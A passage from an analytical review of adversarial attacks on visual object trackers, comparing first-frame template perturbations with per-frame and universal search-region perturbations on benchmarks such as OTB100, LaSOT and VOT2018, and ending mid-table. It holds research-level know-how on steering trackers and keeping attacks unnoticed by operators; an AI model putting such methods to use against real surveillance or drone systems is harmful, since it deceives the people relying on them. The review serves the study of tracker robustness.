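A later template attack, the diminishing-feature attack, makes the target's features resemble those of the background, so that the template no longer identifies a particular object. It does not use the tracker's scores. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* reports that applying this attack to the template alone lowers SiamRPN++ to a success score of 46.7% and a precision of 63.7% on OTB100, about 6 and 8 points lower than with the cooling loss. On LaSOT the difference in success is only about 2 points, and on VOT2018 the diminishing-feature attack is slightly weaker than the cooling loss, with an EAO of 0.139. Chen and colleagues had also found that a loss on features could match a loss on scores, so the evidence on this point is consistent across optimised and generated perturbations.

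*Only Once Attack* keeps the U-Net and the template-only setting but trains with two other losses, one based on the minimum score and one on the minimum intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that the benchmarks use. Judging by their names, the first seems to promote the box that the tracker scored lowest, and the second the box that overlaps least with the correct one. Either would go further than cooling, which only demotes the target and doesn't specify what replaces it.

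The attack can also steer the tracker towards a chosen false target, without touching any later frame, by combining its two basic forms, a location offset and a direction offset. The abstract reports a maximum drop of 68.7%, but it doesn't name the tracker, benchmark or score, or state whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the clean score. The figure therefore doesn't show how far the attack improves on the cooling loss, although a drop of that size in either sense would be far larger than anything in the table above.

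### One perturbation for every search region

The reused perturbation of Nakka and Salzmann also comes from a generator that receives only the template, but the attacker adds it to the search regions and leaves the template clean. Their first loss has the same two parts as that of Yan and colleagues, lowering the target's score and shrinking its box. To this they add a shift loss, which activates a wrong location:

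L_shift = 0.1 L_cls + L_reg

L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tracker assigns to a chosen anchor. If that probability rises from 1% to 90%, L_cls falls from 4.6 to 0.1. L_reg measures how much the anchor's corrected box differs from a preset one. In the untargeted attack, the chosen anchor lies four cells directly below the centre of the map, and its box measures 64 by 64 pixels.

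A square target fills half the width of the 127-pixel template, or about 64 pixels, and appears at the same scale in the search region. With these settings, the false box is about the same size as the target, so the penalty on sudden changes of size hardly applies. The false box is also only four cells from the centre, which is close enough to survive the window penalty.

The perturbation also moves with the tracker's search region. One cell corresponds to 8 pixels of the resized search region, so four cells are 32 pixels, or about 30 pixels of the original frame for a target 60 pixels wide. A single complete push therefore exceeds the precision score's 20-pixel threshold. In the next frame, the tracker centres its search region on the false box, the attacker adds the same pattern, and the false position is again four cells below the centre. If every push succeeded and the box kept its size,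 a stationary target's centre would reach the edge of the search region after four frames. To do this, the attacker has to know where the search region is.

### What does the false position add?

Nakka and Salzmann trained separate generators with different parts of the loss and attacked SiamRPN++ on OTB100 with a budget of 8.

| What the loss rewards | Success (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
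| Nothing (clean video) | 69.5 | 90.5 |
| Lower score for the target | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Smaller box for the target | 50.6 | 72.6 |
| Both of these, without the shift loss | 38.7 | 54.0 |
| Higher score for the false position | 50.1 | 65.8 |
| Preset box at the false position | 65.4 | 86.3 |
| Shift loss alone | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| Lower score for the target, higher score for the false position | 19.1 | 23.8 |
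| All four terms | 14.9 | 18.3 |

Lowering the target's score or raising the false position's score alone leaves precision at about 66%, while doing both brings it down to 23.8%. The two terms that concern the shape of the box lower it by only another 5 or 6 points. A tracker picks the position with the highest score, so an attack that only lowers the target's score may still leave it the highest, and an attack that only raises a rival's score may not raise it enough. Changing both scores closes the gap with a smaller change to each. Chen and colleagues built their ranking loss on the same principle.

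One VOT2018 entry in the same experiment looks wrong. The preset-box term alone supposedly lowers EAO from 0.340 to 0.024, though it barely harms the tracker on OTB100. The two score terms together have the same EAO, so a copying error is likely.

On the long-term part of VOT2018, the long-term version of SiamRPN++ switches to a much larger search region of 850 by 850 pixels whenever its confidence falls below 0.8. This can help it find a lost target but slows it down. With a budget of 8 and no shift loss, the attack reduced the tracker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.61 to 0.53, and its speed from 16.3 to 9.0 frames per second. With the shift loss, F1 fell to 0.18 and speed only to 12.4. Nakka and Salzmann attribute the smaller slowdown to the false box often scoring above 0.8, which keeps the tracker from widening its search. An operator monitoring the tracker's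 confidence would therefore see fewer signs of trouble.

### Steering with twelve patterns

To lead the tracker along a path, the generator needs a direction as input. Nakka and Salzmann supply it through an extra input channel beside the template, a mask that marks where the predicted box should go. Before tracking starts, they generate twelve perturbations, one for each of twelve points around the centre, four cells away. In every frame, the attacker works out which way the box should move and adds the perturbation with the closest direction.

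They tested two kinds of path with a budget of 16. Some paths moved 3 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically per frame in a fixed direction. Others followed the true target at an offset of 80 pixels in each dimension, or 113 pixels in a straight line. Precision here means the share of frames in which the predicted centre lies within 20 pixels of the attacker's path, so a tracker that stays on the true target scores zero on the second kind of path.

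On OTB100, SiamRPN++ followed the diagonal paths in 53.7% of frames and the offset paths in 45.6%. On UAV123, a set of drone videos, the figures were 45.2% and 39.9%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 30.9%, but the four results behind it average 39.9%.) Controlling the tracker is much harder than making it fail, and the attack does so about half the time.

Coarse steps may explain some of the misses. A full push covers about 30 pixels in the example above, while the diagonal path advances just over 4 pixels per frame. The attacker can correct an overshoot only by choosing another direction in the next frame.

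### Does the perturbation depend on the template?

On VOT2018, Nakka and Salzmann reused the perturbation from the first template after every restart, and it still worked. This was an early hint that the perturbation does not have to be recomputed for each new template. With a budget of 8, the number of restarts for SiamRPN++ rose from 69 to 1,524, and EAO fell from 0.340 to 0.017. In their text, they give a fall from 0.261 to 0.020 for this tracker at a budget of 16, but these numbers belong to SiamRPN.

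In the follow-up, *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers*, Nakka and Salzmann found that the trained generator produces nearly the same pattern whatever template it receives. They generated one perturbation from the template of the first video in OTB100 and added it to the search regions of every video in four benchmarks. They tested it on trackers that had not been used to train the generator and compared it with perturbations made from each video's own template.

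| Tracker (OTB100 precision, %, ε = 8) | Clean | Perturbation from each video's template | One perturbation for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 86.2 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| SiamBAN | 91.0 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
| SiamCAR | 90.8 | 37.7 | 37.4 |

SiamBAN and SiamCAR are Siamese trackers that predict boxes without preset anchors. On all three trackers, a perturbation generated from an unrelated video works at least as well as one generated from the video being attacked, so the template contributes practically nothing. In the untargeted attack, the attacker can run the generator once and reuse the stored pattern.

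Nakka and Salzmann attribute this to how the generator is trained. It never sees the search regions, and its single output has to work in all of them, so it learns a general way to disrupt the features that represent objects. The pattern itself supports a more concrete explanation, that something resembling a generic object can match many different templates because Siamese features separate similar objects poorly. With the shift loss, the generator draws a small object-like patch at the false position, whereas Yan and colleagues' perturbations for search regions are concentrated on the target, where they lower its score.

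Without the shift loss, the results varied more between datasets. On OTB100, perturbations made from each video's own template were stronger than the shared one, reducing SiamCAR's precision to 59.9% rather than 77.0%. Perhaps an attack needs some knowledge of a target to hide it, but not to invent a false one. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the shared perturbation was about as strong as the others on LaSOT and UAV123 even without the shift loss.

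Steering also works with shared patterns, and Nakka and Salzmann tested different numbers of them. On the MobileNet version of SiamRPN++, precision along offset paths was 27.3% with four directions, 30.8% with eight, 54.4% with twelve and 39.3% with twenty-three. They describe the change beyond twelve as saturation or a marginal decrease, but a 15-point drop is more than marginal. Finer directions should allow better control, so the patterns themselves are probably the cause.

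Their tests of the loss weights are also relevant to the cooling-shrinking attack. Raising the weight of the false position's score from 0.1 to 1 weakened the untargeted attack, and the same tracker's precision rose from 27.2% to 64.2%. With no shift loss, precision was 61.6%. A useful loss with the wrong weight can thus be worse than none. This fits Yan and colleagues' account of their shrinking loss and strengthens the suspicion that its weight was the problem.

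### A fixed pattern on the template and a patch in the search region

If one pattern works on every video, an attacker can optimise it directly instead of training a generator. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) does this for SiamFC++, an anchor-free Siamese tracker. The method jointly trains a template perturbation that is the same for every video and a small translucent patch for the search region. The attacker adds the patch where they want the tracker to report the target.

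The perturbation and the patch both start as zeros. At each training step, Li and colleagues draw two frames from a video, cut a template from one and a search region from the other, and add the current perturbation and patch. They then compute the tracker's ordinary training loss as if the patch were the correct answer, and change every pixel value of the perturbation and the patch by 0.1 in the direction that lowers this loss. After 8,192 steps, attacking a new video only requires adding the two finished patterns.

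They measured average overlap on the 180 validation videos of GOT-10k, once with the true target and once with the false one.

| What the attacker alters | Overlap with the true target (%) | Overlap with the false target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0 | not reported |
| Template only | 51.0 | 15.6 |
| Search regions only (patch) | 71.4 | 16.0 |
| Both | 15.3 | 84.0 |

With both parts in place, the tracker follows the false target more closely than it follows the real target on clean video. The patch always looks the same, while a real target turns and deforms. Similar-looking random patterns left the overlap with the true target at 73.6%, so the effect does not come from disturbance alone.

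Li and colleagues argue that the attack needs both the patch and the altered template. The patch usually lies on the background and changes no pixels of the real target, so the target still scores high until the altered template lowers its score. The attack therefore does the same two jobs as in the ablation above, but through different inputs. However, the experiment overstates the need for both parts because they were trained together. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained an opaque patch to work with a clean template. The tracker's overlap with the true target fell to 23%, and its overlap with the false one reached 78%. A conspicuous patch can therefore do both jobs alone, but altering the template allows the patch to be fainter.

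Li and colleagues' template perturbation, a single pattern made without any knowledge of the target, lowered average overlap by a third. Yan and colleagues' generator, which tailors its output to each template, lowered the success score on OTB100 by a quarter. The trackers and videos differ, and Li and colleagues' pattern is more visible, so the two results don't show which method is more effective. But they raise the question of how much tailoring helps when an attacker can change only the template.

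Li and colleagues report better steering than Nakka and Salzmann's twelve-direction method, with 79.5% precision on OTB100 against 69.2%. They misquote the second figure, which is Nakka and Salzmann's average for VOT2018. The average for OTB100 is 53.7%, so the real difference is larger. But the two attacks also steered the tracker along different paths, and Li and colleagues left a gap of only 2 pixels between the false target and the true one.

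### Why the search region is the better place

A perturbation made from the template is more effective in the search region, and the tracker's arithmetic suggests why. The score at position u is roughly the product of the template's features φ(z) and the features x_u that the search region has at that position. Altering the template by Δφ gives

φ(z) · x_u + Δφ · x_u

and altering the search region gives

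φ(z) · x_u + φ(z) · Δx_u

In the first line, the same change Δφ applies at every position. The attacker can choose it to lower the target's score, but which position gains depends on what the later frames contain. In the second line, the change Δx_u can differ between positions, so the attacker can lower the score on the target and raise it four cells below. This requires knowing only φ(z), which the template supplies. Since the universal pattern works without the right template, approximate knowledge of φ(z) seems to be enough.

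The search region also gives an attack four times as many colour values to alter as the template does, with 195,075 in its 255 by 255 pixels.

The experiments broadly agree with this account. When Yan and colleagues only lowered the target's score, it mattered little which input they altered. Altering the search region became more effective once the loss also favored a smaller box, and in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments the largest further gain came from adding a false position. A proper test would train the same generator with the same losses and budget for both the template and the search region, which none of these studies did.

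*Only Once Attack* steers trackers by altering the template, which suggests that an altered template can do more than blur the match. It probably works through the box correction, because SiamRPN++ and similar trackers also use the template to compute how far to shift each candidate box. A template that biases this shift in one direction would drag the box that way frame after frame, whatever the background contains.

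The other result comes from optimisation. With a budget of 16 on OTB100, the reused perturbation left SiamRPN++ at 54.9% precision without a false position and 8.0% with one. Chen and colleagues perturbed only the template, with the same budget, and their result fell between those two figures. Attacking the template can therefore do more damage than the cooling generator does, so part of that generator's weakness must come from its losses, its size penalty or its single forward pass.

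## How do first-frame attacks compare with per-frame attacks in cost, visibility and duration?

A first-frame attack takes little computation because the attacker alters one image and then stops, but it usually does less damage than an attack that keeps altering the video. The first frame is also the one an operator is most likely to look at closely.

### What does each attack cost?

Nakka and Salzmann report how long each kind of attack takes on an average OTB100 video. The cooling-shrinking generator perturbs the template in 3 ms, and their own generator takes 8 ms to produce a perturbation that is then reused. Perturbing every search region takes 4,720 ms, or 8 ms per frame for about 590 frames. On VOT2018's long-term videos, which average about 4,200 frames, perturbing every search region takes 33,552 ms.

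They argue that per-frame attacks need more computation in long-term tracking because the search region grows. But their long-term figure still works out to 8 ms per frame, so it doesn't include this increase. Yan and colleagues fix their generator's search-region input at 512 by 512 pixels, so a larger region should add little computation.

For a live attacker, the delay in each frame matters more than the total. Ordinary video leaves 33 ms between frames, which is ample for a delay of 8 ms but usually too short to optimise a new perturbation from scratch. Guo and colleagues measured 326 ms per frame for ten gradient steps against a version of the tracker with the small AlexNet feature network. Their own attack, SPARK, adjusts the previous frame's perturbation in two steps and restarts with ten steps every 30 frames, but it still takes 62 ms per frame.

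Larger trackers make optimisation slower. Chen and colleagues (2021) timed several iterative attacks on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 at more than 1.2 seconds per frame, or about twelve minutes for an average OTB100 video. Their generator took 2.25 ms per frame. The black-box attack by Jia and colleagues computes no gradients but queries SiamRPN++ about 21 times per frame, or about 12,500 times per video.

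First-frame attacks that use optimisation also take time. The 2020 attack by Chen and colleagues runs up to 100 steps, and a single-step attack on the same tracker took 213 ms in the 2021 tests. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 21 seconds, during which a live camera delivers over 600 frames. The delay doesn't matter if the attacker has the image in advance, but it rules out the attack if the attacker first sees the image when the operator draws the box. The first-frame attack that took 3 ms was weak, and the strong results came from a slow one.

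Universal patterns remove almost all of the computational advantage of first-frame attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking*, prepare one perturbation offline and use it on all videos, as Li and colleagues do with their template pattern and patch. An attacker who can write to the stream then only has to add the stored perturbation to each frame.

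In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks against AVTrack, a transformer-based drone tracker that normally processes 79.5 frames per second. Nakka and Salzmann's universal perturbation slowed it to 29.7, adding 21 ms per frame, although applying the perturbation should only take a simple addition. Under another universal method, the tracker ran at 11.4 frames per second, almost the same speed as under an attack that computes a gradient (11.2). The test apparently recomputed patterns that an attacker would have stored, so it does not measure the time needed to reuse them.

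### How much damage does each attack do to the same tracker?

Nakka and Salzmann's main experiment compares the attacks on two fixed trackers. Each cell gives success and precision on OTB100 in percent.

| What the attacker alters | Cost per video (ms) | SiamRPN, ε = 16 | SiamRPN++, ε = 8 | SiamRPN++, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 65.1 / 85.1 | 69 / 91 | 69 / 91 |
| Template | 3 | 55.0 / 73.6 | 60.8 / 80.9 | 59.0 / 79.3 |
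| Every search region, new perturbation each time | 4,720 | 32.5 / 45.8 | 34.8 / 49.3 | 37.1 / 53.1 |
| Template and every search region | 4,720 | 31.0 / 46.8 | 33.1 / 48.4 | 34.7 / 51.0 |
| Every search region, reused perturbation without a false position | 8 | 41.8 / 58.8 | 38.7 / 54.0 | 38.8 / 54.9 |
| Every search region, reused perturbation with a false position | 8 | 14.5 / 17 | 14.9 / 18.3 | 7.0 / 8.0 |

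The reused perturbation with a false position does by far the most damage and takes almost as little computation as the template attack. Differences of a few points in this table mean little. For example, the per-frame attack on SiamRPN++ was weaker with double the budget, and the tracker's precision rose from 49.3% to 53.1%. A larger budget gives the attacker more options, so the change must come from the generator or its training.

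The table also makes the template attack look weaker than it originally was. The attack cut the success score to 52.7% in Yan and colleagues' own test, but only to about 60% in the re-run. The per-frame attack's result barely changed, from 34.9% to 34.8%. The budget limit may have cut off more of the template perturbation. Nakka and Salzmann may also have used the generator trained with the shrinking loss, which left success at 57.8% in the original test.

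Yan and colleagues' original results are therefore the better comparison of the two inputs. On OTB100, SiamRPN++'s success score falls from 69.6% to 52.7% with an altered template, 34.9% with altered search regions and 32.4% with both. On LaSOT, it falls from 49.6% to 39.3%, 18.0% and 16.8%. Altering the template lowers the score about half as much as altering every search region on OTB100, but only a third as much on LaSOT, where the videos are about four times as long. The per-frame attack has a larger advantage on the longer videos even though the altered template stays in use throughout, perhaps because every additional frame is another chance to make the tracker lose its target for good.

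Altering both the template and the search region adds only 1 to 3 points of damage. However, Yan and colleagues used the search-region generator for both, and perturbations designed to work together might add more, as they did for Li and colleagues.

### Does altering more frames explain the gap?

Other studies tested different attacks on the same tracker, SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, using the same 100 videos. Taken together, their results differ from those of the cooling-shrinking attack.

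| Attack | Altered input | Limit on the change | Precision, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-frame optimisation, Chen and colleagues (2020) | Template | ε = 16 | 91.4 / 33.7 |
| Cooling loss, Yan and colleagues | Template | Size penalty | 91.4 / 71.3 |
| IoU Attack, Jia and colleagues (black-box) | Every frame | Stopping rule | 90.5 / 64.4 |
| SPARK, Guo and colleagues | Every search region | Mean change of 1.67 levels | 87.8 / 58.0 |
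| Cooling-shrinking, Yan and colleagues | Every search region | Size penalty | 91.4 / 49.1 |
| BIM, a standard iterative attack, run by Chen and colleagues (2021) | Every search region | Not stated | 91.4 / 44.8 |
| Generator, Chen and colleagues (2021) | Every search region | ε = 16 | 91.4 / 10.5 |
| Reused perturbation, Nakka and Salzmann | Every search region | ε = 16 | 91 / 8.0 |

The optimised first-frame attack does more damage than four of the six attacks that alter the whole video. The choice of loss evidently matters at least as much as the number of altered frames. BIM, for example, was designed to attack image classifiers, while the 2020 attack was built around the tracker's ranking of candidates.

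The rows are not all equally comparable. Jia and colleagues worked without gradients, SPARK takes few steps per frame because it must run during tracking, and five of the eight attacks have no stated ε. The other three all use a budget of 16. Among these, altering only the first frame leaves 33.7% precision, while the strongest per-frame attack leaves 10.5% and the reused perturbation leaves 8.0%. The strongest attacks on the whole video are therefore still clearly more effective, but by a much smaller margin than the cooling-shrinking results suggest.

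SiamFC gives a similar result. It keeps 35% of its clean precision under the 2020 first-frame attack and 25% under FAN, the per-frame generator by Liang and colleagues (2020), although the two studies limit the size of the change differently. More computation doesn't guarantee more damage. FAN needs 10 ms per frame, while an adapted iterative attack, tested on a smaller set of videos, took 3.5 seconds and lowered precision by only 2%.

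### Why can the template attack win in long-term tracking?

On VOT2018's long-term videos, altering the template harms the long-term SiamRPN++ more than altering every search region does, which reverses the usual order. With a budget of 16, altering the template lowers the tracker's F1 score from 0.61 to 0.28, while altering every search region lowers it to 0.46. Nakka and Salzmann don't discuss this result.

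The tracker's speed drops from 16.3 frames per second to 8.5 under the template attack and 7.1 under the per-frame attack, probably because both attacks lower its confidence and make it switch to a larger search region. This region has about eleven times as many pixels as the usual one.

Under a per-frame attack, the wider view can help the tracker, because the template is still clean and a target that had slipped out of the small region may be visible again. The perturbation may also be less effective, because its generator was trained on 255-pixel crops and the wider view is a much larger image. If the template has been altered, however, the tracker compares the altered template with far more background, so there are more places where a wrong match can score well.

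There is little evidence that attacking the template is generally more effective than attacking the search regions. With a perturbation budget of 8, the two attacks are nearly equal, at 0.47 for the template and 0.48 for the search regions. With a budget of 16 on the long-term version of DaSiamRPN, the template attack is weaker, leaving F1 at 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the search-region attack. The reused perturbation with a false position, which keeps the tracker confident, does not depend on a template advantage and lowers SiamRPN++ to 0.08 at full speed.

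### Would anyone notice?

Whether anyone notices an attack depends on how many frames it alters, how much it changes them, and how closely people or software inspect those frames. Most studies measure only the size of the change.

A first-frame attack alters far fewer frames than a per-frame attack. It can alter at most the 48,387 colour values of one template, while an attack on the search regions of an average OTB100 video can alter about 115 million values across 589 frames.

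In an example by Yan and colleagues, their search-region perturbation changes pixel values by an average of 0.98 levels, while strong Gaussian noise changes them by 37.5. The perturbation still does more damage, reducing the success score on OTB100 to 34.9%, compared with 38.9% for the noise. It is concentrated on the target, where the change is larger than the average. The 2020 first-frame attack allows changes of up to 16 levels, but Chen and colleagues give no average, so it is unclear whether the changes to their one altered image are more or less visible than those in a typical frame of a per-frame attack.

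Being "no stronger than random noise" is a poor test of whether an attack is invisible. Jia and colleagues compare their attack with Gaussian noise of the same strength, which alone lowers the precision of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 from 90.5% to 81.8%. Noise that disturbs a tracker this much may well be visible.

The main texts of the papers discussed here describe no experiment in which people or a trained detector tried to pick out altered frames. Chen and colleagues assert that their perturbation budget is imperceptible. Yan and colleagues show example pictures, as do Nakka and Salzmann. In their 2020 paper, Liang and colleagues infer invisibility from structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1. Their altered frames score 0.93 on OTB100 and 0.97 on VOT2018.

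Such an experiment must account for how people use the frames. An operator who draws a box around a target looks directly at the altered patch, perhaps on a paused or enlarged image, and the system may store that image as a record. Each later frame is on screen for only a thirtieth of a second. The proportion of altered frames, one in 590, is therefore a poor measure of the chance of discovery if the altered frame is the only one anyone examines.

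Software could look for different traces of each type of attack. The first frame normally looks much like the second, so subtracting one from the other might expose a perturbation present in only one of them. If an attack reuses the same perturbation across hundreds of frames, averaging the search regions would blur the scene but leave the repeated pattern in place. A per-frame attack avoids this exact repetition but may produce flicker. These detection methods are plausible but untested.

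Delay can also expose an attack. In the 2026 test on AVTrack, one iterative attack cut the tracker's speed from 79.5 to 4.6 frames per second, which an operator would notice even if the changes to the image were invisible. A first-frame attack adds no computation once tracking has begun.

### What remains when the attacker stops?

An altered template stays in use until someone selects the target again. A per-frame or reused perturbation does not change the template, so on the first clean frame the tracker again compares two clean images, and only the position and size of the search region can still be wrong.

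In one case study, Guo and colleagues cropped every frame around the true target so that position errors could not build up. They found that a perturbation worked mainly on the frame it was computed for. When they computed a new perturbation on a random tenth of the frames in OTB100 and reused it in between, the success rate of their targeted attack fell from 69.6% to 17.8%.

Their result for a fixed interval of ten frames, 53.7%, suggests that perturbations last longer. But ten steps at every tenth frame should average one step per frame, and the paper reports 4.6. The extra computation may explain the better result, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. Jia and colleagues also found little carry-over on SiamRPN++, where starting each frame from the previous perturbation lowered EAO on VOT2018 only from 0.134 to 0.129.

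Whether the damage lasts therefore depends on how far the tracker has drifted. In the earlier example of a 60-pixel target, a predicted box that has moved 70 pixels sideways no longer overlaps the target, but the target's centre is still inside the search region. If the attack stops there, the tracker may find the target again in a clean frame. If the target has already left the region, the tracker may stay lost. None of these studies tested this directly by stopping an attack partway through a video and continuing to track.

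The last column below shows the number of frames per restart on VOT2018, which gives a rough idea of how long an attacker has to wait for a failure. It is the benchmark's roughly 21,240 frames divided by the number of restarts that Nakka and Salzmann report.

| What the attacker alters (SiamRPN++, ε = 16) | EAO | Restarts | Frames per restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.340 | 69 | 308 |
| Template | 0.133 | 226 | 94 |
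| Every search region, new perturbation each time | 0.067 | 464 | 46 |
| Template and every search region | 0.075 | 421 | 50 |
| Every search region, reused perturbation with a false position | 0.014 | 1,669 | 13 |

At 30 frames per second, the reused perturbation makes the tracker fail about every half second, and the per-frame attack does so about every second and a half. The 2026 paper by Liang and colleagues reports a slower onset for its per-frame attack on AVTrack. The overlap with the true box first fell below one half after an average of 25 to 95 frames, depending on the benchmark, compared with 176 to 766 frames without an attack. An attacker with brief access to the stream may therefore have enough time to cause a failure, but not necessarily a permanent one.

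### Restarts favour the template attacker

The restarts also distort the comparison between the attacks. Liu and colleagues list re-initialisation among the obstacles to carrying out existing attacks in practice, but on VOT2018 it seems to help the template attacker, who can apparently alter each new template.

Nakka and Salzmann's template attack alters three to five frames per video rather than one, because each restart uses a new template. With a budget of 8, the attack causes 121 restarts in 60 videos, or about two per video, so each video uses about three templates. At 3 ms per template, this takes 9 ms, which matches the reported time. With a budget of 16, there are 226 restarts and nearly five templates per video, which should take about 14 ms. The reported time is 15 ms.

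A per-frame attack, by contrast, loses the drift it has built up each time the tracker restarts from the correct position. This may explain why the template attack is relatively stronger on VOT2018 than on other datasets in Yan and colleagues' results. On VOT2018, it causes a drop in EAO 85% as large as the drop from altering every search region, while the drop in success it causes is half as large on OTB100 and a third as large on LaSOT.

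LaSOT has no restarts, so results on it avoid this distortion. The 2020 first-frame attack causes a large drop there, but the tracker may have lost the target in the first few seconds and never searched near it again. The drop therefore does not show that the altered template is still misleading the tracker at frame 2,000. A researcher could test this by moving the search region back to the true target late in the video while keeping the altered template.

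## Does updating the template undo the corruption or spread it?

Most of the results so far come from trackers that never change their template, but other trackers update it during the video. Updating might weaken a first-frame attack by gradually replacing the altered crop with clean ones. It might also strengthen the attack, because a tracker that has lost its target stores crops of something else. The few direct tests don't settle which effect is stronger.

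### How trackers refresh their picture of the target

The simplest method is a running average, which mixes a small share of the newest crop into the template at every update. UpdateNet replaces this fixed rule with a small trained network that produces the next frame's template from the original template, the accumulated template and the newest crop.

STARK and MixFormer are transformer trackers, which use attention, a learned weighting of how much each part of the input draws on every other part. Both keep the original template and add a second one, which they replace with a recent crop when their confidence is high. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) describes the separate module that computes the confidence score in MixFormer. ROMTrack, another transformer tracker, uses variation tokens to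 carry features over from the previous frame.

ATOM and DiMP train a small classifier during tracking to separate the target from its background, rather than sliding a template over the search region. They start with the first frame and add later crops, which they label using their own predictions. A second component fits the box. Yan and colleagues describe that component as working from the target's initial appearance, so retraining the classifier doesn't update the box-fitting component.

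| Method | Trackers | What an update adds | What remains of the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | Variants of SiamFC | A small share of the newest crop | A share that shrinks with every update |
| Learned blending | UpdateNet | The newest crop, weighted by a network | The original template, as an input to every update |
| Second template | STARK, MixFormer | One recent crop, if confidence is high | The original template, unchanged |
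| Variation tokens | ROMTrack | Features from the previous frame | Features of the original template |
| Retrained classifier | ATOM, DiMP | Crops with the tracker's own labels | A training example, and the appearance used to fit the box |

Only the running average gradually reduces the influence of the first frame. The other methods retain that frame because, if clean, it is the only picture of the target that is certain to be correct. This helps an attacker who alters the first frame, because these methods retain the altered version too.

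### A running average can go either way

Let T_t be the template's features after t updates, x_t the features of the newest crop, and γ the share that each update mixes in:

T_t = (1 − γ) T_{t−1} + γ x_t

Suppose the attacker has added an error Δ to the original features, so that T₀ = φ(z) + Δ. If the tracker stays on the target and the target's appearance doesn't change, every new crop has the features φ(z), and

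T_t = φ(z) + (1 − γ)^t Δ

With γ = 0.01, the error halves after about 69 updates and falls to a tenth after about 229. At one update per frame and 30 frames per second, halving takes 2.3 seconds. At one update every ten frames, halving takes 690 frames, which is longer than the average OTB100 video.

If the tracker has drifted to a background object with features b, each update mixes in b instead. After n such updates the template is

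(1 − γ)^n T₀ + (1 − (1 − γ)^n) b

The attacker's error fades from the template at the same rate as before, but so does the target. After 69 updates, half of the template represents the background object.

A small difference in the initial perturbation can decide whether updating the template undoes the corruption or spreads it. Because the comparison multiplies and adds features, the score of a blended template is the same blend of the separate templates' scores. Suppose a clean template gives the target a score of 0.9 and a similar-looking rival 0.4, while a template made from the rival gives the target 0.4 and the rival 0.9. One perturbed template might give the target 0.7 and the rival 0.6, and a slightly stronger perturbation might give the target 0.6 and the rival 0.7.

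| | Target / rival at the start | After 69 updates | After 229 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker perturbation, tracker stays on the target | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.42 |
| Stronger perturbation, tracker jumps to the rival | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.88 |

Updating reinforces whichever choice the tracker makes first. With a fixed template, the two objects would stay 0.1 apart, and an ordinary change in the target's appearance could reverse their order, whichever one the tracker chose. After 229 updates, such a change is unlikely to reverse it. If the rival leaves the picture after 69 updates and the tracker returns to the target, it needs another 69 correct updates just to reduce the rival's share of the template from a half to a quarter.

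This model is only an illustration. Real targets turn and change size, predicted boxes include some background even when they are roughly right, and the window penalty also affects which candidate the tracker selects. Still, the model suggests that updating should help against weak first-frame attacks and hurt against strong ones, and that the first seconds matter most.

### What a permanent template and a confidence test change

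Now suppose the tracker gives equal weight to the original template and one recent crop. In the example above, a clean original favours the target by 0.5 and a crop of the rival favours the rival by 0.5, so a clean original can offset one bad update. If the stronger perturbation has altered the original, it favours the rival by 0.1, and averaging it with a crop of the rival gives the rival an advantage of 0.3. Averaging it with a clean crop of the target would instead give the target an advantage of 0.2, but the tracker has to find the target before it can store that crop.

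Attention gives more weight to the parts of the templates that match the search region better. MixFormer compares each part of the search region with the parts of both templates and turns the match scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales the results to add up to 1. If a part of the search region has a match score of 2 with a clean recent template and 0 with the altered original, and there are no other scores, the weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 88% and 12%. The tracker would then mostly ignore the altered template. But an attacker could try to design a perturbation that makes the altered template match strongly and get most of the weight.

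A confidence test is meant to keep bad crops out, but a corrupted template can also corrupt the score. In the running example, the winning candidate scores 0.7 whether it is the target or the rival, so a threshold of 0.65 accepts both crops and one of 0.75 rejects both, including the correct crop that would have started to repair the template. MixFormer's separate scoring module could do better, provided its scores don't also depend on the altered template.

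Infrequent updates also leave the tracker exposed at the start. A tracker that considers replacing its template every 200 frames would have two chances to do so in an average OTB100 video and twelve in an average LaSOT video, and until the first one it would have only the altered frame to go by. With a budget of 16, the template attack on SiamRPN++ caused a failure about every 94 frames on VOT2018. A tracker failing at that rate would usually have lost its target before the first replacement.

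ROMTrack works on a much shorter timescale. In the equations that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues give, the features that one layer produces in frame t − 1 feed the next layer in frame t. A bad frame's influence therefore moves up one layer per frame until it reaches the top of the network. With twelve layers, it could affect the carried-over features for about twelve frames, or less than half a second, whereas a running average can accumulate background for minutes. This mechanism also can't dilute an altered first frame, because ROMTrack feeds the original template's features into the comparison in every frame.

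### Are updating trackers easier to attack?

Chen and colleagues claim that trackers that update, such as CREST, MDNet and ATOM, are easier to attack. They reason that adversarial information pushes the model's features in a wrong direction, and that the resulting wrong updates leave the tracker almost unable to work. They cite no source for this claim and did not test such trackers. One sentence earlier, they write that the absence of updates "makes it possible to encounter attacks", which suggests that a fixed template is the weakness. Both statements can be true, since a fixed template can't recover and an updated one can get worse, but they don't establish which kind of tracker an attack harms more.

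The best-controlled evidence comes from attacks on the search region. Guo and colleagues built updating versions of three SiamRPN trackers using dynamic Siamese tracking, which learns from recent frames how to adjust the template's features. They attacked these versions with SPARK perturbations computed on the original trackers, which keep the template fixed. Precision on OTB100 is in percent, and the values under attack are calculated from the reported drops.

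| Feature network | Fixed, clean / attacked | Updating, clean / attacked | Steering success, fixed / updating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
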